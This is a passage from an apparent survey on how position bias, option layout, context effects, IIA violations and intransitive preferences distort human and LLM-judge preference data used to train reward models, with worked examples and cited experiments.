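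Suppose the better of two responses has a reward 0.5 higher than the other, and the position bias δ is 0.8. Without position bias, the better response would win 62% of the time. With it, the better response wins 79% of the time when it comes first and 43% when it comes second. If the order is random, it wins 61% of the time on average, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model that ignores order gives a reward gap of 0.43, slightly smaller than the true gap. If the better response always comes first, the estimated gap is 1.3. If it always comes second, the estimated gap is −0.3, which ranks the worse response higher.

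The same formula explains why close pairs flip more often, even if the judge's bias is constant. With a reward gap of 3, the better response wins 98% of the time when it comes first and 90% when it comes second.

Some datasets do present pairs in a fixed order. RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, lists the preferred response first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first response would get a perfect score unless the evaluators shuffled the pairs, as Norman and colleagues did. In training, a fixed order does the most damage when position matches a feature the reward model can recognise. If a dataset always shows the new model's response first, a reward model can learn to give that model's style an undeserved 0.8 of extra reward. In fully optimised RLHF with β at 0.1, that multiplies a response's odds by about 3,000.

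Random order prevents this, because every kind of response then comes first equally often. The remaining distortion depends on δ. When δ is 0.8, random order lowers the better response's win rate by less than two percentage points. When δ is 3, it shrinks the inferred gap from 0.5 to 0.09, and most of the labels mainly reflect which response came first.

Cai and colleagues prove that averaging the two orders always pulls the win rate toward 50% but never changes which response is ahead. The shrinkage isn't quite proportional. With δ at 0.8, a gap of 0.5 shrinks by 14% and a gap of 3 by 9%. As a result, no single set of scores reproduces all the averaged win rates exactly, although the mismatch is usually small.

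### What the remedies cost

Zheng and colleagues proposed two remedies. Developers can randomise the order, which requires no extra comparisons and works on average over many pairs, but position can still bias individual labels. Or they can run each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie, as Bansal and colleagues did with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The second remedy doubles the number of judgments, and its effect on the reward depends on how conflicting verdicts are handled. In the example, if the two verdicts are independent given the reward gap, the better response wins both comparisons 33% of the time, the worse one wins both 12% of the time, and the verdicts conflict in the remaining 54%. Counting each conflict as half a win for each response gives the better one a 61% win rate again, so the inferred gap is still 0.43. Discarding the conflicts raises its win rate to 73%, which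 implies a gap of 1.0, twice the true one.

The doubling is exact under these assumptions, whatever the size of δ. The odds of winning in both orders are the product of the odds in each order, so the log-odds add up to (0.5 + 0.8) + (0.5 − 0.8), and the position bias cancels. A model that makes the same mistake in both orders would break the independence assumption. The table shows the results for a true gap of 0.5:

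| Method | Inferred gap, δ = 0.8 | Inferred gap, δ = 3 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.43 | 0.09 | No extra judgments |
| Both orders, conflicts count as half a win | 0.43 | 0.09 | Twice the judgments |
| Both orders, conflicts discarded | 1.0 | 1.0 | Twice the judgments, and 54% or 90% of pairs lost |
| Order term in the model | 0.5 | 0.5 | No extra judgments if the order varies |

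Discarding conflicts also removes a disproportionate share of close pairs, because the judge flips most on those. The reward model is then trained on fewer examples of the small improvements that distinguish good responses from slightly better ones. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* describes a milder rule for judges that can declare ties. If one order produces a tie and the other a winner, the rule keeps the winner, and only pairs with opposite winners remain unresolved.

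Averaging the log-odds from both orders is more precise than averaging the verdicts. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) show in *BayesJudge* that this separates quality from position, which judgments in a single order cannot do. In the example, the log-odds that the better response wins are 1.3 when it comes first and −0.3 when it comes second. Their average is the true gap of 0.5, and half their difference is δ. But one verdict per order doesn't reveal the log-odds, so developers need either a judge that reports reliable probabilities or enough pairs to estimate a shared δ.

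With enough data, evaluators don't need to show every pair in both orders. Suppose A comes first against B, B comes first against C, and C comes first against A. If we add the log-odds that the first response wins in each comparison, the quality gaps cancel and leave 3δ, where δ is the effect of coming first. Cai and colleagues prove that δ can be estimated whenever the comparisons contain a loop in which the order effects don't cancel. They tested this on human preference data with five order-sensitive judges, keeping only 5% of the swapped presentations. Predictions from a model that ignored order became much worse, while those from models with an order term remained stable.

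A single δ per judge is still a simplification, since position may matter more for some pairs than for others. Cai and colleagues simulated this variation and found that it made the recovered ranking less accurate, but that including the order term still worked better than ignoring order.

Developers can also save money by running the second order only when a flip is likely. Of the 95 verdicts that JEV reversed in Li and colleagues' test, only 3 had a confidence of 0.9 or more. *Will the Judge Flip?* trained a simple classifier on a judge's internal activations during the first comparison, and it predicted flips better than the judge's verdict and other clues from outside the model did. Another option is to train the judge to be consistent, but the training has to reward correct verdicts too. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% by adding three worked examples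 to the prompt, which made each call four times as expensive, and they warned that the more consistent verdicts might not be more accurate.

### Ratings depend on the layout of the scale

A judge giving an absolute rating sees only one response, but the order in which the possible scores are listed can still bias its choice. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) asked six open-weight models to score single responses on a five-point rubric. They rearranged the score descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each position, which means an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first only 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, and GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no bias.

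If a rubric lists the scores from 1 to 5, a judge that favors the last option will be lenient, and reversing the list would make the same judge harsh. Like other differences in severity, this does little harm if the layout is the same for every response. In a pairwise comparison, however, a fixed order always helps one response at the expense of the other.

When a judge scores several criteria at once, their order also affects the scores. In the most extreme case, moving a criterion to a different place in the prompt changed its average score by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. A developer who asks for accuracy before clarity may therefore get different scores from one who asks for clarity first.

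Layout can also change which response gets the highest score. When Xu and colleagues averaged scores over ten layouts, the top response differed from the top response under the standard layout for 15% to 41% of prompts. These figures probably overstate the bias, because averaging can break ties that occur under a single layout. GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no preference for any position in the list, still changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts.

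Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options made almost no difference, but adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging over three layouts improved agreement with human scores 70% as much as averaging over ten did, while repeating one layout ten times improved it only 8% as much. Rating nine responses under three layouts takes 27 judgments, whereas comparing every pair in both orders takes 72.

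## How the other options shown change a judgment

Replacing one of two responses or adding a third may change how a judge evaluates the responses that remain, because the judge now compares them with something different. Psychologists call these shifts context effects. They differ from the effects of swapping the order of two responses, which leaves the options the same. Three context effects matter for AI feedback: contrast, attraction and compromise.

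Contrast makes a response seem better when the other response is weak and worse when it is strong. In the egg example, "About six minutes" looks good beside the wrong answer and curt beside the fuller one.

People are more likely to choose an option when it is shown with a similar but clearly worse one. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) introduced this attraction effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. In an experiment from *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014), people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, and only 14% took the riskier gamble. Adding a decoy that hardly anyone chose, a 23% chance of $507, raised that share to 28%.

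The compromise effect, which Simonson described in 1989, is people's tendency to favour the middle option. *Context Effects without Context Attribute Balance as a Reason for Choice* (2005) suggests that people who can't decide which attribute matters more find a compromise easiest to justify. For example, suppose a rater is comparing two answers to a question about boiling eggs: "About six minutes" and a longer one that mentions cold water. Adding a two-page guide as a third answer makes the one that mentions cold water the middle option, so the rater may become more likely to choose it.

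Attraction and compromise effects need a third option, so they can affect a listwise ranking but not an isolated pair. Pairs that developers extract from a ranking can still carry both effects. Contrast needs only two responses, but it does limited harm in a pair. If each response's perceived quality moves away from its partner's by a quarter of the gap between them, every gap looks 1.5 times as large. The winner stays the same, and a stronger drift penalty in RLHF would offset the change. Contrast does more damage to scores that judges give side by side, because each response's score then depends on its partner.

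### Decoys among realistic options

Frederick and colleagues doubt that the attraction effect matters much outside experiments that describe every option in numbers. In one study, people chose between televisions described by price and a numerical rating of picture quality. Adding a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57%. When photographs showed the picture quality instead, the target's share fell from 53% to 35% with the decoy, although chance could explain that drop. A repeat of the study with about 4,000 people again found the attraction effect with numbers, and found no effect with photographs.

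Frederick and colleagues found no significant attraction effect across 27 studies in which people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute directly. They found one significant effect in the opposite direction, which they call repulsion. The share of people choosing Volvic water fell from 70% to 52% when the list also included "Duck Fart Spring Water".

Later results are more mixed. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, collected more than 22,000 choices among consumer products and found the effect in 23 of 24 conditions. On average, people chose the target about 1.5 times as often as its competitor. The effect was weaker with bar charts than with numbers, and when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy. Because a bar chart still shows an exact quantity, this experiment doesn't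 refute the finding about tastes and photographs. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* found the effect with some shapes but not others, and attributes the difference to whether one option as a whole really dominates the decoy.

Judging a chatbot's response is more like tasting a drink than comparing numbers in a table, because the judge has to read the response to find out how good it is. Attraction may therefore be weak when people rank whole responses. Repulsion could also occur, with a bad response making a good one in the same style look worse. None of these experiments tested either effect on chatbot responses.

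### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Standard reward models leave no room for any of this. They assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio between the chances of choosing A and B stays the same whatever else is on the list. In the Plackett–Luce model, the chance of choosing A is exp(r_A) divided by the sum of exp(r) over the whole list. Dividing A's chance by B's cancels that sum:

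P(A) / P(B) = exp(r_A) / exp(r_B) = exp(r_A − r_B).

No other response appears in the result. Bradley–Terry makes the same assumption when developers apply its scores to longer lists.

Near-duplicates show why the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is an unrealistic assumption. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that guesses a person's favourite pet. Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" each win half the time. If the list also includes "feline", the cat lovers should split between "cat" and "feline" while "dog" keeps its half. But IIA requires "dog" and "cat" to remain equally likely, and since "feline" has the same value as "cat", the model gives each word a third.

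The error arises because the model adds independent random noise to each response. In reality, a person's liking for "cat" and their liking for "feline" are correlated.

The attraction effect is a more serious violation because adding an option to the list increases the votes for an existing option. That doesn't happen when a new option merely takes votes from its near-duplicate. Such an increase is impossible if each person picks the option they value most and those values don't depend on the list.

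### How near-duplicates can reverse a reward

Xu and colleagues show how near-duplicates can make a reward model favour the kind of response that most people like less. Suppose 60% of judges prefer one kind of response, 40% prefer another, and nobody distinguishes between responses of the same kind. If judges choose from two responses of the majority's kind and one of the minority's, the majority's votes split evenly, giving its two responses 30% each, and the minority's response wins with 40%. Fitting a reward model to those shares gives the minority's response a reward advantage of log(0.4/0.3), or 0.29. In fully optimised RLHF with β at 0.1, that advantage multiplies the response's odds against either of the other two by about 18.

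They suggest turning a choice from a list into several pairs as a possible fix. Whether this works depends on what the judges report. If they name only a favourite, and the developers record it as beating each of the others, the minority's response enters two winning pairs whenever it wins, while a majority response enters only one winning pair against the minority's. The error remains. Complete rankings avoid it, because 60% of judges place both majority responses above the minority's. The table shows the reward that each method would infer from the same judges:

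| What the judges provide | How developers fit it | Advantage of the majority's kind |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | Bradley–Terry | 0.41 |
| One favourite from three | Plackett–Luce | −0.29 |
| One favourite from three | Split into pairs | −0.29 |
| A complete ranking of three | Plackett–Luce | 0.69 |
| A complete ranking of three | Split into all pairs | 0.41 |

Xu and colleagues tested the problem with responses to one question, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 gave concise answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the judges, who preferred a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. Another was trained on the judges' favourites from lists with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. It did worse than guessing and tended to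 score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. This was because the judges had chosen a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but GPT-4 had written 75% of the answers, so each of its answers was chosen less often, on average, than a GPT-3.5 answer.

Results from one prompt and simulated judges can't show how common the problem is in practice. Xu and colleagues also say the flaw is "not pronounced" in the usual pipeline, which fits a reward model to pairs and then optimises the language model against it. InstructGPT's method of splitting full rankings into all their pairs also avoids this particular error.

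Pairs can still distort the result when a training method treats the language model's own probability of writing a response as that response's reward. Suppose the majority's idea has 10 equally likely wordings and the minority's has 100. If a method makes each majority wording 1.5 times as likely as each minority one, to match a 60–40 preference, the majority's idea appears only 15/(15 + 100), or 13%, of the time. Xu and colleagues prove that SLiC has a similar fault, and suggest that it would favour ideas that take longer to express, since they can be worded in more ways. Standard RLHF adjusts the probabilities of an existing model, so it doesn't have to make the probability of each wording match the votes.

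### Language models choosing from lists

LLM judges also sometimes change their preference between two responses when a third response is replaced. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models judge responses A and B alongside a third response, then replaced the third. On UltraFeedback prompts, the preference between A and B reversed in 7.1% of cases for the larger model and 10.5% for the smaller one when the third response came last. When it came first, the rates were 13.5% and 17.0%. The researchers kept A and B in the same order, but they report no test that repeated an identical list, so some of the reversals might have occurred even without replacing the third response.

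In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had JEV, a judge that returns probabilities, sort bank customers' messages and other short texts into categories. They measured the log-odds between the correct label and its strongest rival, then added a third label. On close calls, even a label from an unrelated subject shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23 after they corrected for run-to-run noise. A shift of 0.2 turns an even choice into 55–45. With 255 labels, the shift reached about 1, enough to turn an even choice into 73–27.

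The direction of the shifts depended on similarity. A label resembling the wrong answer took votes from it and helped the correct one, which is the opposite of attraction. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the correct label's average probability barely fell, from 0.656 to 0.640. Under IIA, it would have fallen to about 0.49. JEV therefore behaved much as Xu and colleagues expect people to, although it didn't treat the paraphrase as fully equivalent to the wrong answer, since the paraphrase received only about a third of their combined share instead of half.

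Rajput and colleagues then asked JEV a separate yes-or-no question about each label, which resembles an absolute rating. The other labels now had almost no influence, but the highest-scoring label was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than the label JEV chose directly from the list. Seeing the other options had evidently given JEV useful information as well as distorting its choices.

Other models do show attraction when researchers describe the options in numbers. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters. One candidate for a nursing job, the target, had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and a rival had the reverse. The decoy had two years and five, so it was worse than the target on both counts. Averaged over all candidate orders, such a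 decoy helped the target in all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and in five of six with GPT-4. A warning in the prompt did not remove the effect. GPT-4 also showed strong signs of a compromise effect, favouring a candidate more when adding another made the existing candidate's experience the most balanced. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that applicants could exploit the attraction effect by submitting a second, inferior CV.

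Older results for products are mixed. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that a decoy raised its target's share of GPT-4's choices by 38 percentage points when the target was the more expensive product, and by 5 points, which could be chance, when it was the cheaper one. With Flan-T5, a decoy lowered an expensive target's share by 18 points, but the model had chosen the expensive product almost every time without a decoy, so the share had little room to rise.

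Hiring and shopping tasks reduce each option to two numbers, a format that favours the attraction effect in people. Results from these tasks are weak evidence about how the same models would rank essays or chatbot answers.

### Ratings also have a context

When a person rates responses one at a time, a decent answer may get a low score after a superb one and a high score after several bad ones. Psychologists call this sequential contrast. In the opposite effect, assimilation, a score moves toward the score of the previous item. Frederick and colleagues note that psychologists have found plenty of evidence for both.

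Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, from the 1960s, describes how a whole set of items affects a rating. A person judges an item partly by its position between the worst and best items and partly by its rank:

J = w × (s − min) / (max − min) + (1 − w) × (rank − 1) / (N − 1).

Here s is the item's quality, N is the number of items, and the rank counts up from the worst. J runs from 0 for the worst item to 1 for the best, and w sets the relative weight of the two parts.

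With w at 0.5, a response of quality 5 scores 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the other responses in its batch have qualities 2, 3, 4 and 10. It is 3/8 of the way from worst to best and ranks second best of five, so its J is 0.56. If the others have qualities 2, 8, 9 and 10, the range is the same but the response ranks second worst, and its score falls to 2.9.

The theory predicts happiness ratings of 1, 3.7, 6.3 and 9 for the four evenly spaced sales figures in Hsee and Zhang's poetry experiment. These are fairly close to the average ratings from students who saw all four figures.

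The range part also explains why tepid and warm water seem less different to someone who has first felt hot water, a result Frederick and colleagues describe. The hot water stretches the range. In the same way, one brilliant response in a batch could make a rater see less difference between an acceptable response and a good one.

These effects mostly add noise if every rater sees a random mixture of responses, but they bias the ratings when batches differ systematically. Suppose one team rates an early model's outputs and another rates an improved successor's. Each team spreads its scores over the range it sees, so the same response can score lower in the second batch, and a reward model trained on both will underestimate the improvement. Both this problem and drift in severity affect pairwise comparisons less. A language model used as a rater avoids the influence of earlier items if it starts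 each rating with an empty context, although examples in its prompt could have the same effect.

### Choosing the best and the worst

Best–worst scaling is a listwise method that Jordan Louviere developed in the late 1980s. The judge sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst rather than ranking them all. If a judge picks A as best and D as worst from A, B, C and D, those two choices give the order of every pair except B and C, which is five of the six. A simple score for an item is the number of times it was picked as best minus the number of times it was picked as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared.

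In 2017 Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad compared best–worst scaling with ratings by having people judge how positive or negative English words and phrases were. They repeatedly split each method's judgments into random halves and checked how well the scores from the two halves agreed. With the same total number of judgments, best–worst scaling was significantly more reliable. But each best–worst judgment requires reading four items, which takes little extra time with single words and much more with long responses. Agreement between halves also shows only that the scores are repeatable.

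Asking judges for the worst response also protects against distortion from near-duplicates. Suppose a list like the Oppenheimer one has three similar responses, which 70% of judges favour, and a different one, which 30% favour. The different response is best 30% of the time and worst 70% of the time, so its score, the first rate minus the second, is −0.40. Each similar response is best 23% of the time and worst 10% of the time, so it scores 0.13. Training on the five pairs from each judgment gives the similar responses an advantage of 0.85 over the different one, exactly what separate pairwise comparisons would give. Training on favourites alone would put them 0.25 behind.

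Best-worst scaling doesn't remove attraction or compromise effects, since the judge still sees four options at once. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study, each word appeared in several different sets, which averaged out some of the influence of the other words shown with it. A developer with only four responses to a prompt always shows them together, so each response is always judged against the same three others.

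### The reward depends on which responses compete

Developers usually sample the responses being compared from a language model, and the sample affects what the reward model can learn. If both responses to every medical prompt include a safety warning, no comparison shows whether the warning improves a response, and the reward model gets no training signal to reward it. Absolute ratings might provide that signal if raters score responses with warnings higher than warning-free responses to other prompts.

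When judges compare answers in longer lists, the range of answers sampled also affects their judgments. Suppose judges are evenly split between a short and a medium answer when they see only those two, but prefer the medium one 60% of the time when the list also includes a very long answer. If half the training pairs come from lists with a very long answer, the medium answer wins 55% of the time overall and earns 0.2 more reward than the short one. With β at 0.1, that difference multiplies the medium answer's odds against the short one by about seven. A different sample of lengths would have given a different reward, even with the same judges and the same tastes.

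Xu and colleagues' result implies that success can make this problem worse. When judges pick one favourite from a list of n, the reward turns against the majority's kind of response if the share of judges who prefer it is below

F = (z − zⁿ) / (1 − zⁿ − (1 − z)ⁿ),

where z is the share of the language model's responses that are of that kind. F is the average share of the majority's kind on lists that contain both kinds. For pairs it is always one half, so a majority is always enough. With lists of four and 70% support, the reward is correct until about 88% of the model's responses are of the kind most people want. If developers then collect new lists and train a new reward model on them, it will favour the other kind.

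## When preferences form a cycle

Even if judges only ever see two responses at a time, their verdicts may not fit any ranking. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which psychologists call intransitivity. Carelessness can cause this, but so can a perfectly consistent rule. Suppose a judge gives three responses these marks:

| | Accuracy | Style |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 2 |
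| C | 9 | 1 |

The judge picks the more accurate response if the gap in accuracy is more than one point, and otherwise the one with better style. A and B are one point apart in accuracy, so A wins on style. B beats C for the same reason. But C is two points more accurate than A, so C beats A.

The rule is sensible if the judge can't reliably tell an 8 from a 9, but small differences add up. A developer who starts with C and switches whenever another response wins could move to B and then to A. Each switch would be an improvement according to the judge, but the developer would end up with a response that loses to C.

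Ratings can't form a cycle, because if A's score is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's. The resulting order can still be wrong. A rater who sees one response at a time can't apply the judge's rule, which depends on the gap between two responses. The rater has to use a different rule, such as adding the two marks, which gives all three responses a 10. Counting accuracy double puts C first, and counting style double puts A first. Both weightings remove the cycle, but neither shows how much style should count.

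Contradictions can return if developers turn ratings into comparisons and treat close scores as ties. If scores within half a point count as ties, a 4.0 ties with a 4.4 and the 4.4 ties with a 4.8, but the 4.8 beats the 4.0.

### Tversky's gamblers

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) looked for people who follow this kind of threshold rule. His five gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step down the list lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1/24. A divided disc showed the chances without numbers, so the prizes were easier to compare than the chances. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were adjacent and the better chance when they were far apart.

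Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose choices showed this tendency. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. One student preferred the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but took the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15% of the time. The majority choices of six students contained a cycle, and Tversky found the violation statistically significant for five of them.

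In an interview afterwards, one student described the threshold rule almost exactly. When asked whether the rule could lead to intransitive choices, the student answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." In general, the students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

Tversky selected the participants, so his experiment can't show how common cycles are, and he didn't design it to. The spacing of the gambles also mattered. Of 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with these gambles, but only 6 did when the steps in probability were twice as large.

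### Circular preferences or changing ones

Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if someone chose it more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that this rule can make a person who merely changes their mind look irrational. They imagine an academic who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer of two meeting places. From nearest to farthest, the places are ABC on the first day, BCA on the second and CAB on the third. She has a clear order every day, but over the three days she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

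Changing preferences can only produce cycles up to a certain strength. In any ranking, at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" are true, so the three win rates can't add up to more than 200%. Changing preferences can therefore explain three win rates of two-thirds, but not three of 70%.

For a loop of five gambles, the limit is 4. The win rates of the student described above add up to 4.10, which is not far over the limit for someone who made each choice 20 times. Regenwetter and colleagues tested this student's choices against all the limits that apply to five gambles and found that chance could easily explain the violations (p = 0.34). Six of Tversky's eight students exceeded at least one limit, but only one did so significantly.

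Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened, using three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 tests found a significant violation, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level, and both came from the same student. They also reanalysed 107 sets of choices pooled across participants in earlier studies, and four had significant violations.

In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson used a Bayesian method to compare several explanations of Tversky's data, and Tversky's own explanation performed best. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the comparison left out preferences that change but are always transitive. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, later designed lotteries around a known mathematical paradox and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choices, even after they considered explanations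 based on changing but transitive preferences.

A simple version of the paradox uses three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

- A pays $2, $4 or $9.
- B pays $1, $6 or $8.
- C pays $3, $5 or $7.

Lotteries A, B and C all pay $5 on average. But A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations of payouts, and the same is true of B against C and C against A. Anyone who always chooses the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

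Regenwetter and colleagues show that most of the data are compatible with transitive preferences, but this doesn't prove that the preferences were transitive. Someone who followed a circular rule a third of the time and otherwise chose at random would also produce three win rates of 67%. The violations Tversky found all went in the direction he had predicted, and a student described the rule, so some people probably do use it. People can prefer options in a circle when researchers design the options for that purpose, but there is little evidence that they often do so otherwise. None of these experiments involved AI responses.

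### Cycles from pooling judges

The meeting-place example has the same structure as a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three annotators rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each annotator's ranking is transitive.

Clearer criteria or a second look might lead a single judge to reconsider a cycle in their own preferences, but more care won't remove a Condorcet cycle, because the annotators want different things. Most comparison datasets don't contain enough information to distinguish the two, since an annotator often judges only one pair of responses to a prompt.

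Averaging ratings always breaks a Condorcet cycle, but sometimes only because one annotator habitually uses more of the scale. Suppose the annotator who ranks them ABC gives scores of 7, 4 and 1, while the other two give their favourite a 5, their second choice a 4 and their last choice a 3. The averages are 4.7 for A, 4.0 for B and 3.3 for C, which matches the first annotator's ranking. That annotator may care more than the others, or may just use more of the scale.

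Pooled human judgments sometimes mix conflicting rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, analysed choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a runaway car should hit. They fitted several rankings at once and estimated that 59% of choices followed a ranking that protects children and pregnant women. Another 26% followed one that protects doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women.

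### How often LLM judges contradict themselves

Published rates of non-transitive preferences in LLM judges range from below 1% to over 30%, largely because researchers count different things. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare chatbots' responses to the same instructions. They showed the judge each pair in both orders, averaged its probabilities, and counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) checked sets of four responses and counted a set as inconsistent if it contained any contradiction. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare news summaries. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions.

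| Source | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | Cycles and contradictions involving ties | 4.0% to 8.5% of threes |
| Same judge, no tie range | Almost entirely strict cycles | 0.25% to 2.9% of threes |
| Tripathi and colleagues, two Llama 3 models | A beats B and B beats C, but A doesn't beat C | 7.6% and 10.8% of samples |
| Wang and colleagues, four models | Any contradiction, including ties | 7.2% to 32.4% of fours |
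| *LFQA-HP-1M*, three models | Strict cycles, where still possible | 4.7% to 15.3% of threes |
| Gupta and Kumar, four models | Strict cycles | 0.8% to 4.1% of threes |

If every verdict were a coin toss, 25% of triples would form a strict cycle, since two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are circular. Ties add many more ways to be inconsistent. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found contradictions in 21% to 23% of triples when they used the tie range, and in at most 2% when they didn't. A judge that can't tell a small difference from no difference will often produce such contradictions without having circular preferences.

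The choice of cases also affects the rate. *LFQA-HP-1M* leaves out groups of three responses in which one has already won both of its comparisons. These groups can't form a cycle, so leaving them out raises the percentage. Larger sets give a judge more chances to contradict itself, because a set of five contains ten groups of three, while a set of four contains only four. For Llama 3.1 70B, Wang and colleagues report a rate of 7.2% for sets of four and 15.2% for sets of five.

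Cycles can be rare among sets of three summaries and still occur in many documents. Gupta and Kumar compared eight summaries of each document, which makes 56 sets of three, and found at least one cycle in 33% to 67% of documents, depending on the judge and the criterion. They regard this as a serious inconsistency that the low overall rates hide. But a single wrong verdict in an otherwise consistent ranking of eight summaries creates six cycles if it reverses the best and the worst, and none if it reverses two neighbours. The number of cycles is therefore a poor measure of how far a judge is from a consistent order.

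The cycles also did little damage to the final ranking. Gupta and Kumar ranked the systems by win rate, then by the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts, and compared both rankings with human coherence scores. Switching to the second ranking Raised agreement slightly for one judge, lowered it slightly for another and left it unchanged for two. With eight systems, each of those changes amounts to one pair swapping places.

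### Separating real cycles from noise and position bias

Random errors alone could produce cycles as often as most of these studies found them. Suppose three responses have true scores one point apart, so that each beats the next best 73% of the time and the best beats the worst 88% of the time. If a judge compares each pair once, about 13% of such trios will form a cycle.

Researchers can test whether cycles come from noise or from a threshold rule by repeating the comparisons and checking whether one direction is more common. Under the Bradley–Terry model, noise produces the cycle A, B, C exactly as often as its reverse, whatever the gaps between the scores, while a threshold rule produces cycles in only one direction. However, a judge that always misjudges one particular pair will also produce the same cycle each time, so repetition doesn't rule out that kind of error.

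Position bias can create a one-directional cycle too. A judge that always picks the first response will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if the pairs appear in that order. A real cycle can also be mistaken for position bias. The method described earlier for estimating position bias from a loop of comparisons assumes that the quality gaps cancel around the loop. In a real cycle of 70% win rates they don't, and the method would estimate a position bias of 0.85 for a judge that has none. Showing at least some pairs in both orders prevents both mistakes.

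Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare each pair of three similarly good chatbots in both orders, and found that most contradictions involved position bias. All three verdicts stayed the same in both orders on 217 of the 805 instructions, and only one of those instructions produced a contradiction. At least one verdict depended on the order on the other 588, and 67 of those produced a contradiction. Part of this difference would be expected anyway, because stable verdicts tend to involve clearer gaps and therefore fewer ties.

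Asking the judge to reason before answering made its verdicts less dependent on order, but raised the number of contradictions from 68 to 153. This may be because the judge, after reasoning, gives its verdict a probability near 100%. If it reaches opposite verdicts in the two orders, the probabilities average to about 50%, which counts as a tie.

Wang and colleagues reduced contradictions by changing how they combined the verdicts from the two orders. Their baseline recorded a tie whenever the verdicts differed. Their new method added up the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie across both orders and chose the most likely outcome. This lowered the contradiction rate for sets of four from 7–32% to 2–8%. Agreement with the reference verdicts also rose, but their measure counts every wrong tie as an error, so producing fewer ties would raise agreement by itself.

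More capable models seem to have fewer cycles in their preferences, but position bias explains some of the trend. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured the preferences of 20 models and found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles when the choices involved Quora questions. Leaving out models with a strong position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60. On tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, no significant trend remained after a similar exclusion.

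Chawla and colleagues present the best evidence that noise and position bias do not explain all inconsistency. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and isotope half-lives, many times and in both orders. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Inconsistencies remained significant even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed.

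Cycles may arise because a model contains several transitive rankings and draws on different ones for different comparisons. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking, especially for half-lives and moral dilemmas. On factual questions, the extra rankings seemed to reflect confusion about particular items. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in some of its rankings and 41st in another.

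Their statistical test is stricter than a test for cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it requires A's win rate against C to be at least as high as the higher of those two win rates. A judge with a single ranking could fail this test without any cycle, because A and C may differ in so many ways that they are harder to compare. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate multiple rankings from errors that are correlated across comparisons. They tested the models' own choices among short items, not the models' judgments of response quality.

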